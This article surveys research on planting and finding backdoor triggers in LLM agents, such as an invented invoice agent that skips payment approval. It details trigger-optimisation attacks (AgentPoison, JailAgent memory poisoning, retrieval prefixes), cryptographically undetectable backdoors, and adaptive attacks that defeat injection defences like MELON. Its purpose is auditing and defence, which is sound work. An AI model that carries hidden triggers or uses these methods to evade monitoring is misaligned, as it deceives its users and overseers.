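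Pham and Le look for a system prompt that makes a model answer one chosen question wrongly and everything else normally. They argue that such a search inherently has nothing to guide it, because working prompts are isolated from one another, whereas prompts that break a model's safety rules form a broad region that a search can approach step by step. Their own results suggest that gradual progress is possible here too. Their search scores each prompt by how often it produces the wanted wrong answer on ten paraphrases of the target question and how often it produces right answers on 20 ordinary questions, so a half-working prompt scores better than a useless one. A language model first rewrites the prompt in response to its failures. A greedy search then changes single words, often by adding typos, and keeps any change that helps.

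On Llama2-13B, the accuracy score for the targeted question was 82 after rewriting and 33 after the word changes, and the whole process cost about $2 per target. The score on ordinary questions also fell, from 82 to 67, so the attack was less selective than intended. Pham and Le knew the triggering question from the start and searched for the rule to go with it, whereas an auditor has the rule and must find the question. Still, the result shows that word-by-word changes can guide a search without access to the model's weights.

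A searcher can't tell in advance whether a backdoor will respond to inputs that only partly match its trigger. Weeks without a signal could equally mean that the agent is clean or that it has a backdoor trained to respond only to the complete trigger.

### Halving the pool

If a single token is enough to activate the behaviour, testing tokens separately is wasteful. The searcher can put half of the 30,000-token vocabulary into one input. If the agent skips approval, the active token is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeatedly halving the set that contains the token isolates it in 15 tests, because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$, which is just over 30,000.

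Repeating each test a few times can be enough to handle noise. Suppose the agent skips approval 90% of the time when the token is present and 5% when it is absent. If the searcher runs each test five times and takes the majority result, any one decision is wrong less than 1% of the time. The 15 tests then take 75 runs, and all 15 decisions are right at least about 88% of the time.

The method needs some strong assumptions:

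- The pool contains exactly one active token.
- The token works wherever it stands, whatever surrounds it.
- No other token suppresses the behaviour.
- The agent processes an input with 15,000 unrelated words in the usual way.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for the invoice agent. The payment system may cut notes off after a few hundred characters, or the agent may ask a human about a page of random words. In either case, the searcher would conclude that the trigger was absent and run every later test on the wrong half. Testing both halves guards against this, since exactly one should activate the behaviour.

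Shorter inputs still greatly reduce the number of tests. If the note has room for 100 tokens, 300 inputs cover the vocabulary, and seven more tests find which token triggered the behaviour within the input that produced it.

Triggers that need several tokens are harder to find. For a rule like Kaneko's, which requires a set of three strings in any order, a random half of the tokens contains all three only about one time in eight. The searcher can instead list all the tokens in a fixed order and find the shortest run from the start of the list that activates the behaviour. The last token in that run must belong to the trigger. By keeping it in every later input and repeating the search, the searcher can find all three in about 45 tests.

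This method also fails when the trigger is a fixed phrase, because the phrase's tokens must be adjacent and in order. A list of 30,000 tokens contains only about 30,000 of the 27 trillion possible three-token sequences. Even covering every two-token sequence would take an input of about 900 million tokens. Halving is much more practical for someone who already has an input that set off the behaviour, such as an invoice the agent paid without approval, because the phrase is then somewhere in a page of text.

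### What replaces gradients

With white-box access, one gradient calculation gives a rough ranking of every possible replacement for a token. Without it, the searcher has to try replacements and count the results, or get a direction from somewhere else. AgentPoison, the memory attack by Chen and colleagues from 2024, combines both approaches. It searches for a trigger $T$ by solving

$$\min_T \; L_{\text{uni}}(T) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(T) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; L_{\text{coh}}(T) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

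$L_{\text{uni}}$ falls as triggered requests move away from ordinary ones in vector space, $L_{\text{cpt}}$ falls as triggered requests move closer to each other, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms depend only on the embedding model, whose weights the attacker has. $L_{\text{coh}}$ uses GPT-2, a small surrogate, to measure how unnatural the text is. Only $L_{\text{tar}}$ depends on the agent's own language model. It is the negative of the probability that the model takes the harmful action. The two $\eta$ values are upper limits.

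At each step, the search uses the embedding model's gradient to select 500 possible replacements for one randomly chosen token. It narrows these to 100 using GPT-2's scores for the text, filters them further by the limit on $L_{\text{tar}}$, and continues from the best few.

If the agent's model returns no probabilities, Chen and colleagues propose estimating $L_{\text{tar}}$ from $N$ sample requests $q_i$. In essence, the estimate is the attack success rate with a minus sign:

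$$\hat L_{\text{tar}}(T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the agent takes the target action on } q_i \text{ with } T\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They also give a number of samples that guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\gamma$:

$$N \ge \frac{128\,d\,\ln(12/\epsilon) + 64\,\ln(4/\gamma)}{\epsilon^2}$$

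Here $d$ measures the complexity of the family of functions that the guarantee covers. They call the method efficient because $N$ grows only polynomially, but the constants are large. An error of 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 89,000 samples even when $d$ is 1. The bound requires so many because it covers all possible requests at once. For one fixed trigger, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision on the average success rate with about 185 runs. Testing 100 candidates at each step would still take 18,500 agent runs per step.

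Counting also gives the searcher no way to choose between candidates that are far from a working trigger, because they all score zero. AgentPoison avoids this problem by using distances in vector space to guide the search and the count only to reject candidates. Chen and colleagues tested each term by removing it, using GPT-3.5 as the agents' model, and the results suggest that the search relied mostly on the signal from the embedding model. Without $L_{\text{uni}}$, retrieval of the poisoned entries fell from 80% to 57% for the driving agent and from 66% to 26% for the question-answering agent. Removing $L_{\text{tar}}$ had mixed effects on the rate of the final harmful outcome, which barely changed for the driving agent, fell from 59% to 46% for the question-answering agent, and rose from 58% to 84% for the healthcare agent.

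A surrogate can provide the missing direction when it responds to text much as the target does. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on open embedding models and then used them against an OpenAI embedding model accessible only through an interface. Such transfer is plausible between embedding models trained on similar text, since a request that is unusual for one is likely to be unusual for another. This reasoning doesn't apply to a planted backdoor, because the hidden rule is in the target's weights and a surrogate that wasn't trained on the poisoned data doesn't contain it.

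Another substitute for gradients is to train the attacker. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model with weights $\phi$ writes a candidate text $x$, and the searcher gives it a reward $R(x)$ of 1 if the target shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The update follows the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x)\big]$$

where $p_\phi(x)$ is the probability that the attacking model writes $x$. The gradient on the right is taken through the attacker's own weights, so the target only has to reveal whether the attempt worked. Texts that succeed become more likely, along with similar ones. A trained attacker can then start on a new target with what it learned from old ones, as Gray Swan's system did with successive Claude models.

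If no attempt succeeds, every reward is zero and training doesn't change the attacker model. For a three-token phrase with no signal from partial matches, an attacker model with no useful prior knowledge would take as long to succeed for the first time as random guessing. Seeing the tool calls can help, because the searcher can then give partial rewards for intermediate steps. Training also favours whatever succeeds most easily. An attacker model rewarded for causing unapproved payments may learn to write a persuasive injected instruction and never try anything close to the planted phrase. Chang and colleagues considered training a language model for their search but decided against it because it would require too much computation for an attacker with limited resources.

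### Triggers that only have to win retrieval

Chang and colleagues attack systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants one document among many. It contains a malicious instruction, which they call the attack fragment, and a short prefix, the trigger fragment, which makes the document rank highly so that the system retrieves it when a user asks an ordinary question. AgentPoison's trigger, by contrast, has to appear in the user's request.

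This search is easier because every query returns a graded score. The system ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's. For a question $q$, a prefix $x$ and an attack fragment $D$, the score is

$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\Vert\, D)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $\Vert$ means joining the texts. The attacker can calculate this exactly from the vectors that the interface returns. A prefix that falls just short of the top five results has a visibly higher score than a hopeless one, and there is no need to run the agent at all.

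Their search uses the cross-entropy method, which keeps a table of probabilities for every token at each of ten positions. All tokens start equally likely. In each round it draws 5,000 prefixes from the table, scores them, and keeps the best 20%. It then moves the table towards the tokens that were common among those:

$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{(t)}(v) + \alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

Here $p_i^{(t)}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ in round $t$, $\hat p_i(v)$ is the fraction of the best prefixes that have $v$ at position $i$, and $\alpha = 0.55$ sets the size of the update. Thirty rounds take at most 150,000 calls. On commercial embedding models, the search cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per target question.

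A ten-token prefix has about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possibilities, and the search tries only a tiny share of them. With a vocabulary of 30,000, choosing the best token for each position in turn would take 300,000 calls, only twice as many as the search uses. Most of the saving over trying every prefix therefore comes from the graded score, and much less from the sampling method.

Chang and colleagues prove that their search needs few samples if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each token. Real embedding models satisfy this only roughly. When the researchers scattered the prefix's tokens at random through the document, retrieval stayed at about 80% or higher for five of eight embedding models but fell to 6% for OpenAI's model. Searching directly on the OpenAI model still achieved 90% retrieval, so the method can work even where the assumption fails.

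They also show that finding a prefix that guarantees the malicious text will be retrieved from an unknown collection is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for every case is known or expected. In practice, the attacker only needs a good prefix. Across 11 document collections, the malicious text was never retrieved without a prefix and almost always retrieved with one in most collections. The size of the collection made no clear difference to the attack's success, but the similarity of the competing documents to the question did. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

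Retrieval places the planted text in the language model's input but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In a test where the planted document told open models to give a fixed answer, the success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model and document collection. In a multi-agent system using GPT-4o, one poisoned email led to the theft of login keys in over 80% of trials.

This kind of search could work on the invoice agent if the agent retrieved old invoices as examples and the searcher could query the same embedding model. If the rule is in the agent's weights instead, the searcher can't get a comparable score through the interface.

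### A limit from cryptography

Under a standard assumption, some triggers provably cannot be found by any efficient black-box search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a hidden mechanism to the classifier, then sells customers small changes that guarantee approval, such as changes to the last digits of the requested amount.

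The mechanism uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key that produces a signature for any message and a public key that checks whether a signature is valid. The company treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. A checking procedure runs alongside the ordinary classifier and overrides its output only when the signature is valid. To backdoor an application, the company computes the right signature with its secret key and writes it into the low-order digits.

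All three premises of the pessimistic argument hold here by design. There are astronomically many possible signatures, and someone without the secret key gets no useful feedback from an almost correct one. If a random guess had a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being valid, finding a valid signature at 1,000 guesses a second would take about $10^{28}$ years.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

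Even an auditor who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, though they may notice the checking procedure and so detect that the backdoor exists. An auditor who has seen backdoored applications can replay them exactly, but even a large collection of them does not help in making a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

They also built backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this as strictly stronger than the black-box guarantee, since the auditor can run every black-box test and also inspect the model. But these constructions give up non-replicability, because the key is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any input. Anyone who compares one ordinary input with its backdoored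 version can recover the key.

These results all concern classifiers, and those that assume the auditor has the weights cover only networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the latter also require weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), work from 2024 extended white-box undetectable backdoors to language models. That work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code hides how it works, which remains impractical. Kaneko cites a different method, also from 2024, that compiles cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights.

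*LoRo-Mark* (2026), which uses secret keys to watermark agents, says that designs for classifiers cannot be reused directly because agents reason over many steps and call tools. But tools could also make a cryptographic backdoor easier to build. A tool can run ordinary code, including a cryptographic signature check, so an attacker who controls the software around the model wouldn't need to hide that check in the model's weights.

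### Whether ordinary backdoors reach the limit

Most backdoors in the research literature come from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and Kaneko argues that this process cannot produce cryptographic protection. The attacker labels a set of examples according to a secret rule and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail.

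Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. On new sequences, the attacker's and defender's models both had about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of the training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

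The theorem assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of labelled examples, including triggered ones. A black-box auditor can label any input by sending it to the agent, but first needs some inputs that contain the trigger. These would have been easy to find in Kaneko's number experiment, because half of all random sequences were triggers. If the trigger is an unknown phrase in an invoice note, random inputs would almost never contain it. Kaneko acknowledges this difficulty and treats it as a separate question from whether the rule can be learned from examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or puts the rule in an external tool.

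So ordinary fine-tuned backdoors lack the protection of a signature, but they may still be very hard to find without access to the model's internals. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights alone, without running the model. Its top candidate was a token from the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models were small, and the method identifies one token, not the whole phrase. Even so, knowing one token of a three-token phrase, but not its position, would reduce the 27 trillion candidates to 2.7 billion. At 1,000 queries a second, this would shorten the search from more than 800 years to about a month.

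## Locating the words that matter in a given input

After catching the invoice agent paying a bill without approval, an auditor can look for the cause in what the agent read on that run. The basic test is masking, which means removing or blanking part of the input and running the agent again. If the agent asks for approval once a phrase is gone, the phrase was necessary for the agent to skip approval on that invoice.

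Suppose the invoice contains 40 phrases, and the agent skips approval in 90% of runs on the full text but only 5% of runs without the trigger. The auditor masks each phrase in turn, runs the agent five times, and flags the phrase if the agent skips approval at most twice. The search takes 200 runs. It misses the trigger about once in a thousand searches and flags at least one irrelevant phrase in fewer than a third of searches.

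The auditor must also choose what replaces the masked words. Deleting them can leave a broken sentence, and a placeholder can make the invoice look damaged. The agent may refer the invoice to a human because it looks damaged, and the auditor would then wrongly attribute the referral to the missing phrase. The auditor can catch this error by masking each phrase twice, once by deleting it and once by substituting neutral words of similar length. An effect that appears with only one method probably comes from the mask.

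Over a long run, the agent may also take a different path for reasons unrelated to the mask. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replaying the recorded run. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, changes only what its tools returned, and compares the next tool call with the original.

But the agent's recorded reasoning can carry a trigger's effect forward. If the agent wrote at step three that this supplier needs no approval, masking the trigger phrase at step nine leaves that conclusion in the context. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measured this effect in a defence that removes malicious instructions from tool results. Attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases when the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, and in 0.29% when the defence blanked that reasoning too. A masking test should therefore also blank whatever the agent wrote after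 it first read the phrase.

### From phrases to single words

The first stage of JailAgent, the attack by Mao and colleagues, automates masking and uses probabilities instead of repeated runs. It starts with a request $x$ and the model's output $y$, a sequence of $T$ tokens. A parser picks out the noun and verb phrases, $g_1$ to $g_m$, and JailAgent matches each phrase to its tokens. A trigger consisting of punctuation or a stray preposition could fall outside every phrase, and the search would then never test it.

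JailAgent measures the model's confidence in its output by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Masking phrase $g_j$ gives a new input, $x^{(g_j)}$, and the fall in confidence is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(g_j) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}\big(x^{(g_j)}\big)$$

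This number depends only on the tokens in the output. To capture changes among the alternatives as well, JailAgent compares the next-token distributions before and after masking:

$$\hat D(g_j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{v \in K_t} P_t(v)\,\log\frac{P_t(v)}{Q_t(v)+\varepsilon}$$

$P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ with the original input, and $Q_t(v)$ is its probability with the phrase masked. $K_t$ is the short list of most likely tokens that the model returns for the original input. If $v$ is missing from the list for the masked input, $Q_t(v)$ counts as zero, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

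The inner sum would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, if it covered the whole vocabulary and used no $\varepsilon$. The approximation can be quite rough. For example, a token whose probability falls from 30% to 1% should add about 1.0 to the sum, but it adds 5.9 if it also drops off the masked list and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion.

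The final score combines the two measures:

$$I(g_j) = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}\big(\Delta\mathcal{L}(g_j)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{N}\big(\hat D(g_j)\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}$ rescales the measures to make them comparable, and their weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are both 0.5 in the experiments. JailAgent keeps the two phrases with the highest scores, repeats the test on each of their tokens, and selects up to four tokens per phrase. For a text with 40 phrases of three tokens each, this takes 47 evaluations, including one of the original text. Masking every token separately would take 121.

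Suppose, as an invented example, that the note on a bill for 4,200 pounds reads "Blue pallets returned to north depot", and "north depot" is the trigger. The agent outputs two tokens. The first is "pay" or "ask", and the second is the correct amount or a wrong one. Mao and colleagues don't specify how they rescale the measures, so the table shows each one divided by its largest value.

| Masked phrase | Probability of "pay" | Probability of the right amount | Fall in log-probability | Shift in distributions | Score |
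|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| "Blue pallets" | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| "north depot" | 0.06 | 0.98 | 2.71 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| "4,200 pounds" | 0.85 | 0.02 | 3.95 | 1.87 | 1.00 |

JailAgent would keep both the trigger and the amount for the token-by-token stage, but it would rank the amount first.

### Influence and activation

The amount gets the highest score because the output repeats it. Without the figure, the agent no longer has the amount to pay, so the probability of the original output drops sharply. But the agent is still almost as likely to skip approval. A high score therefore shows that a phrase influenced the output, but not necessarily that it triggered the unintended action.

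Scoring only the decision to pay would be an improvement, but it would still pick up words that the agent needs for any payment at all. For example, without the word "invoice" in the request, the agent might neither pay nor ask. An auditor can cancel out this effect by comparing the unintended action with the normal one:

$$\Delta_{\text{choice}}(g) = \log\frac{P(\text{pay} \mid x)}{P(\text{ask} \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{pay} \mid x^{(g)})}{P(\text{ask} \mid x^{(g)})}$$

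In the invented case, this score is 4.9 for "north depot" and 0.5 for the amount. But the auditor has to know the unintended action and name the normal alternative. The auditor also has to run the usual test of the phrase on other invoices.

Mao and colleagues start with ordinary requests and extract the words that contribute most to the model's answers. These words don't need to activate anything at this stage. For a question about an invoice total, they would be words about the invoice and the total, even if the agent has no backdoor.

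The attacker then creates the connection by poisoning the agent's memory. JailAgent looks up synonyms and antonyms of the extracted words in WordNet, a lexical database. It uses the synonyms to write a memory entry that closely resembles the original request, and attaches content built from the antonyms or from terms suggesting danger. When a user makes a similar request, the agent is likely to retrieve this entry. The attack does not change the user's prompt. The extracted words are triggers only because the attacker has planted a memory entry that matches them, so finding such words in a clean agent is not evidence of a hidden rule.

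### A closed model and an open memory

JailAgent requires an unusual mixture of access. The attacker can read the agent's memory store and add a few entries, but cannot directly access the agent's core language model. To get the probabilities, the attacker runs a local surrogate model on the same prompts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well on agents that are completely black-box.

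An auditor can reasonably use a surrogate to find the words that carry a question's meaning, because most capable models will rely on roughly the same ones. But a surrogate lacks any rule planted in the agent's weights, so to find that kind of trigger the auditor has to run the masking test on the agent itself.

Mao and colleagues tested the two terms of the score by removing each in turn. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps, a GPT-4o agent under the full attack retrieved poisoned entries for 73.8% of questions. This fell to 58.1% without the log-probability term and 62.0% without the distribution term. The last two results differ by only nine of the 229 test questions, too few to show which term matters more. On a medical-records agent, removing either term lowered retrieval by six or seven percentage points.

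These results suggest that both terms help, but to show how much the extraction stage contributes overall, the ablation would need a run with randomly chosen words. Other parts of JailAgent mattered about as much. The attack uses a small model to rank ten candidate answers, and cutting that model's training data by 80% reduced retrieval to 58.5%. Mao and colleagues say this model chooses the final output, which seems to require more control over the agent than write access to its memory.

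### Two cues at once

Masking one phrase at a time can fail when an invoice contains more than one cue. Suppose a phrase in the note and a code in the supplier's reference are each enough to make the agent skip approval. The agent still skips approval when the auditor masks only one of them, so the auditor wrongly concludes that neither is a trigger.

If the cues work only as a pair, masking either one stops the behaviour, so the auditor finds both. But each cue then appears to account for the whole effect on its own. An auditor who then inserts only one cue into a clean invoice will not see the behaviour and may wrongly dismiss the original finding.

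The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to share credit among the parts of an input. It averages the effect of adding a word over every possible order in which the words could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a set of words that doesn't include word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the rate of skipped approvals when only the words in $S$ are visible. With two cues, a cue's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added second.

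| | Either cue is enough | The cues work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped approvals with both cues | 90% | 90% |
| With one cue | 90% | 5% |
| With neither | 5% | 5% |
| Fall after masking one cue | 0 points | 85 points |
| Rise after adding one cue alone | 85 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each cue | 42.5 points | 42.5 points |
| Interaction between the cues | −85 points | +85 points |

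Shapley values reveal redundant cues that masking one cue at a time misses. But they are identical in the two columns, so they don't show whether either cue is enough or both are needed. The interaction in the last row shows this. It is the rate with both cues, minus the rate with each cue alone, plus the rate with neither. A negative value means the cues duplicate each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

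*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives an example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately, such as SHAP (based on Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to masked inputs), mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

### The cost of finding interactions

Measuring every interaction quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. Older methods list all groups of words up to a chosen size, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about 20 words or other input features. SPEX raises the limit to about 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which introduces a later method designed to need fewer queries, describes SPEX as the first robust interaction method to reach that scale.

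SPEX treats the model's output as a function of which words are visible:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}\,F(k)$$

The mask $m$ is a string of ones and zeros, with a 0 for each masked word. The string $k$ has a 1 for each word in a group, $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the visible words in that group, and $F(k)$ is the group's coefficient. Masking one word of a group flips the sign of that group's term. In the two-cue example, with rates written as fractions, each cue has a coefficient of −0.21 whether either cue is enough or they work only together. The pair's coefficient is −0.21 in the first case and +0.21 in the second.

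SPEX relies on nearly all of the $2^n$ coefficients being close to zero and on the large ones belonging to small groups, usually of fewer than five words. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into a few hundred bins and add up those in each bin, so a large coefficient is often the only large one in its bin. Switching selected words between visible and masked then changes the sign of the bin's total in a pattern that identifies the coefficient's group of words. An error-correcting code, like those that protect data on a noisy line, makes the pattern readable even when the model's outputs vary.

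The number of queries is roughly $C\,2^b\,t\log_2 n$. Kang and colleagues use three sets of masks ($C = 3$), $2^8$ bins in each ($b = 8$), and a code designed for groups of up to about five words ($t = 5$). The table compares this with simpler methods, assuming one query gives a usable probability.

| Method | Queries for 40 phrases | Queries for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mask one at a time | 41 | 1,001 |
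| Also mask every pair | 821 | about 500,000 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 3,900 | about 100,000 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | about 38,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.1 trillion | about 10³⁰¹ |

For a short invoice, masking every pair takes much less compute than SPEX and finds both kinds of two-cue trigger. SPEX is more useful for long documents. On large inputs, it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score single words. Those tests mostly used small models, including a sentiment classifier and a three-billion-parameter Llama. For generated text, SPEX uses the probability of the original answer as its score, so an invoice amount that the agent copies into its output would also rank highly.

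SPEX takes much longer with text-only access. With 20 runs for each mask, a minute per run and a hundred agents in parallel, it would take more than five days on a 1,000-word document. An auditor who only needs one set of words that triggers the behaviour can use far fewer runs. They go through the phrases in order, masking each one and leaving it masked if the agent still skips approval. The phrases left at the end are enough to cause the behaviour, and all of them are needed. If two cues are redundant, this finds only one of them. To find the other, the auditor can restore everything except the first cue and repeat the process. For 40 phrases, the two passes take about 80 tests, each with a few runs, but one wrong decision early on affects all the later ones.

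SPEX also works poorly when a trigger has many necessary parts, like Kaneko's backdoors that required up to ten strings. With ten strings, the effect is spread over 1,024 coefficients of less than 0.001 each, which violates SPEX's assumption that only a few are large. If the auditor has an input that contains all ten strings, single masks find them easily, because masking any one of them stops the behaviour.

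### Masking as a defence

Several defences use masking while an agent is running to decide whether the user's request or some retrieved text caused a tool call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs a second copy of the agent with the user's request masked. This copy receives everything the tools have returned, along with a neutral task such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If both copies make similar tool calls, the user's request can't have caused them, and MELON stops the agent.

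Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office agents. Averaged over four kinds of injection, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 16.06% of the time without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. MELON also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 68% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. It raised false alarms on nine of the ordinary tasks (9.28%). In each, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, and Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real risks rather than errors.

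Of 66 examined attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. Most of the others involved differences between the two runs, such as one repeating a lookup that the other had already done.

MELON's test shows whether retrieved text is enough to cause an action without the user's request. This suits injected instructions but not the invoice trigger, which changes how the agent does something the user asked for. An invoice is also itself a request for payment, so the masked copy might try to pay ordinary bills too. A match would then not show whether the phrase in the note had any effect.

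Kim and colleagues remove one source at a time. When the agent proposes a sensitive action $Y$, such as sending a message or writing a file, they calculate

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C$ is the full context and $X$ is either the user's request or one tool result. This is JailAgent's log-probability test applied to whole documents, with a proposed action as the output. In the default setting, the defence cleans any tool result whose score, divided by the length of $Y$, exceeds the user's. The agent then chooses its action again.

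On DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and alters a shop's product catalogue, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. Ordinary task success fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 38% longer.

Commercial interfaces often don't return the necessary probabilities, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a smaller open model. Models with more than 12 billion parameters gave near-perfect defence in their tests. The substitution works because injected instructions are in plain language, and most models respond to them similarly. But the smaller model, like JailAgent's surrogate, would probably not react to the invoice phrase.

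Removing one source at a time also works poorly when cues are redundant. If two tool results carry the same instruction, removing either one leaves the action about as likely as before. Both scores are then close to zero, as is the user's, so the comparison depends mostly on noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction across several sources, and suggest testing groups of sources with methods like Shapley values. They consider such attacks hard to write because natural-language instructions tend to concentrate their influence in one place, and they report good results against multi-turn attacks on AgentDojo.

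He and colleagues rewrite the tool results but keep the facts the agent needs for its task. Their defence turns structured data such as function calls into ordinary sentences and changes direct commands into statements about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The defence then replays the latest step with the rewritten results and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes. When only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

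On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 16.89% to zero, while the time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds. The results depend heavily on how the text is rewritten. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks still succeeded when structured data was turned into sentences without changing the commands.

He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence, feedback on which tool calls the defence had blocked, and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. MELON had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases, but the automated attacker succeeded against Gemini in 82% of them with MELON in place. With their own defence in its strictest setting, it succeeded in 6.6% (four of 61 cases, Wilson interval 3% to 16%).

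This replay runs on the agent's own model, so a hidden rule in the weights would still be active. But the rewriting targets text that reads like an instruction, so a phrase such as "north depot" could stay unchanged. The agent would then skip approval in both runs.

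## Recovering a planted trigger from the model's outputs

Masking needs an input that has already set off the targeted behaviour. An auditor who tests the invoice agent before the company starts using it has no such input, and may not know what the bad behaviour would be. Trying phrases blindly takes far too long unless partial matches give a signal. But an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model has to use many poisoned examples, and these leave traces in the text the model writes and in the probabilities it assigns to each next word. Several published methods look for these traces. Some recover the trigger, while others detect only whether the model has a backdoor.

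### Finding the harmful output first

A language model learns to predict each token of a reply from the prompt and the reply so far. If many poisoned examples contain the same reply, the model learns that the trigger leads to the reply's first token and that each token leads to the next. The links between the reply's tokens don't depend on the trigger, so someone who supplies the right first token can often get the rest of the reply without the trigger.

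Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), built a scanner on this idea. It takes 20 ordinary prompts, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply, and averages the model's predictions for the next token over all the prompts:

$$\bar P(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(v \mid x_i,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ prompts, $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ are the reply tokens chosen so far, and $v$ is a candidate for the next one. In a backdoored model, the right first token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt, whereas a clean model's replies soon diverge because the prompts ask for different things. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the training, that the average probability of each further token in the attacker's reply has a high lower bound. With only 20 prompts the average is noisy, so BAIT follows several of the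 most likely tokens at each step. It drops unpromising branches using entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

This makes the search much smaller. Llama 2's vocabulary allows $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token replies, but BAIT only has to try the 32,000 possible first tokens, which takes 640,000 queries for the first step.

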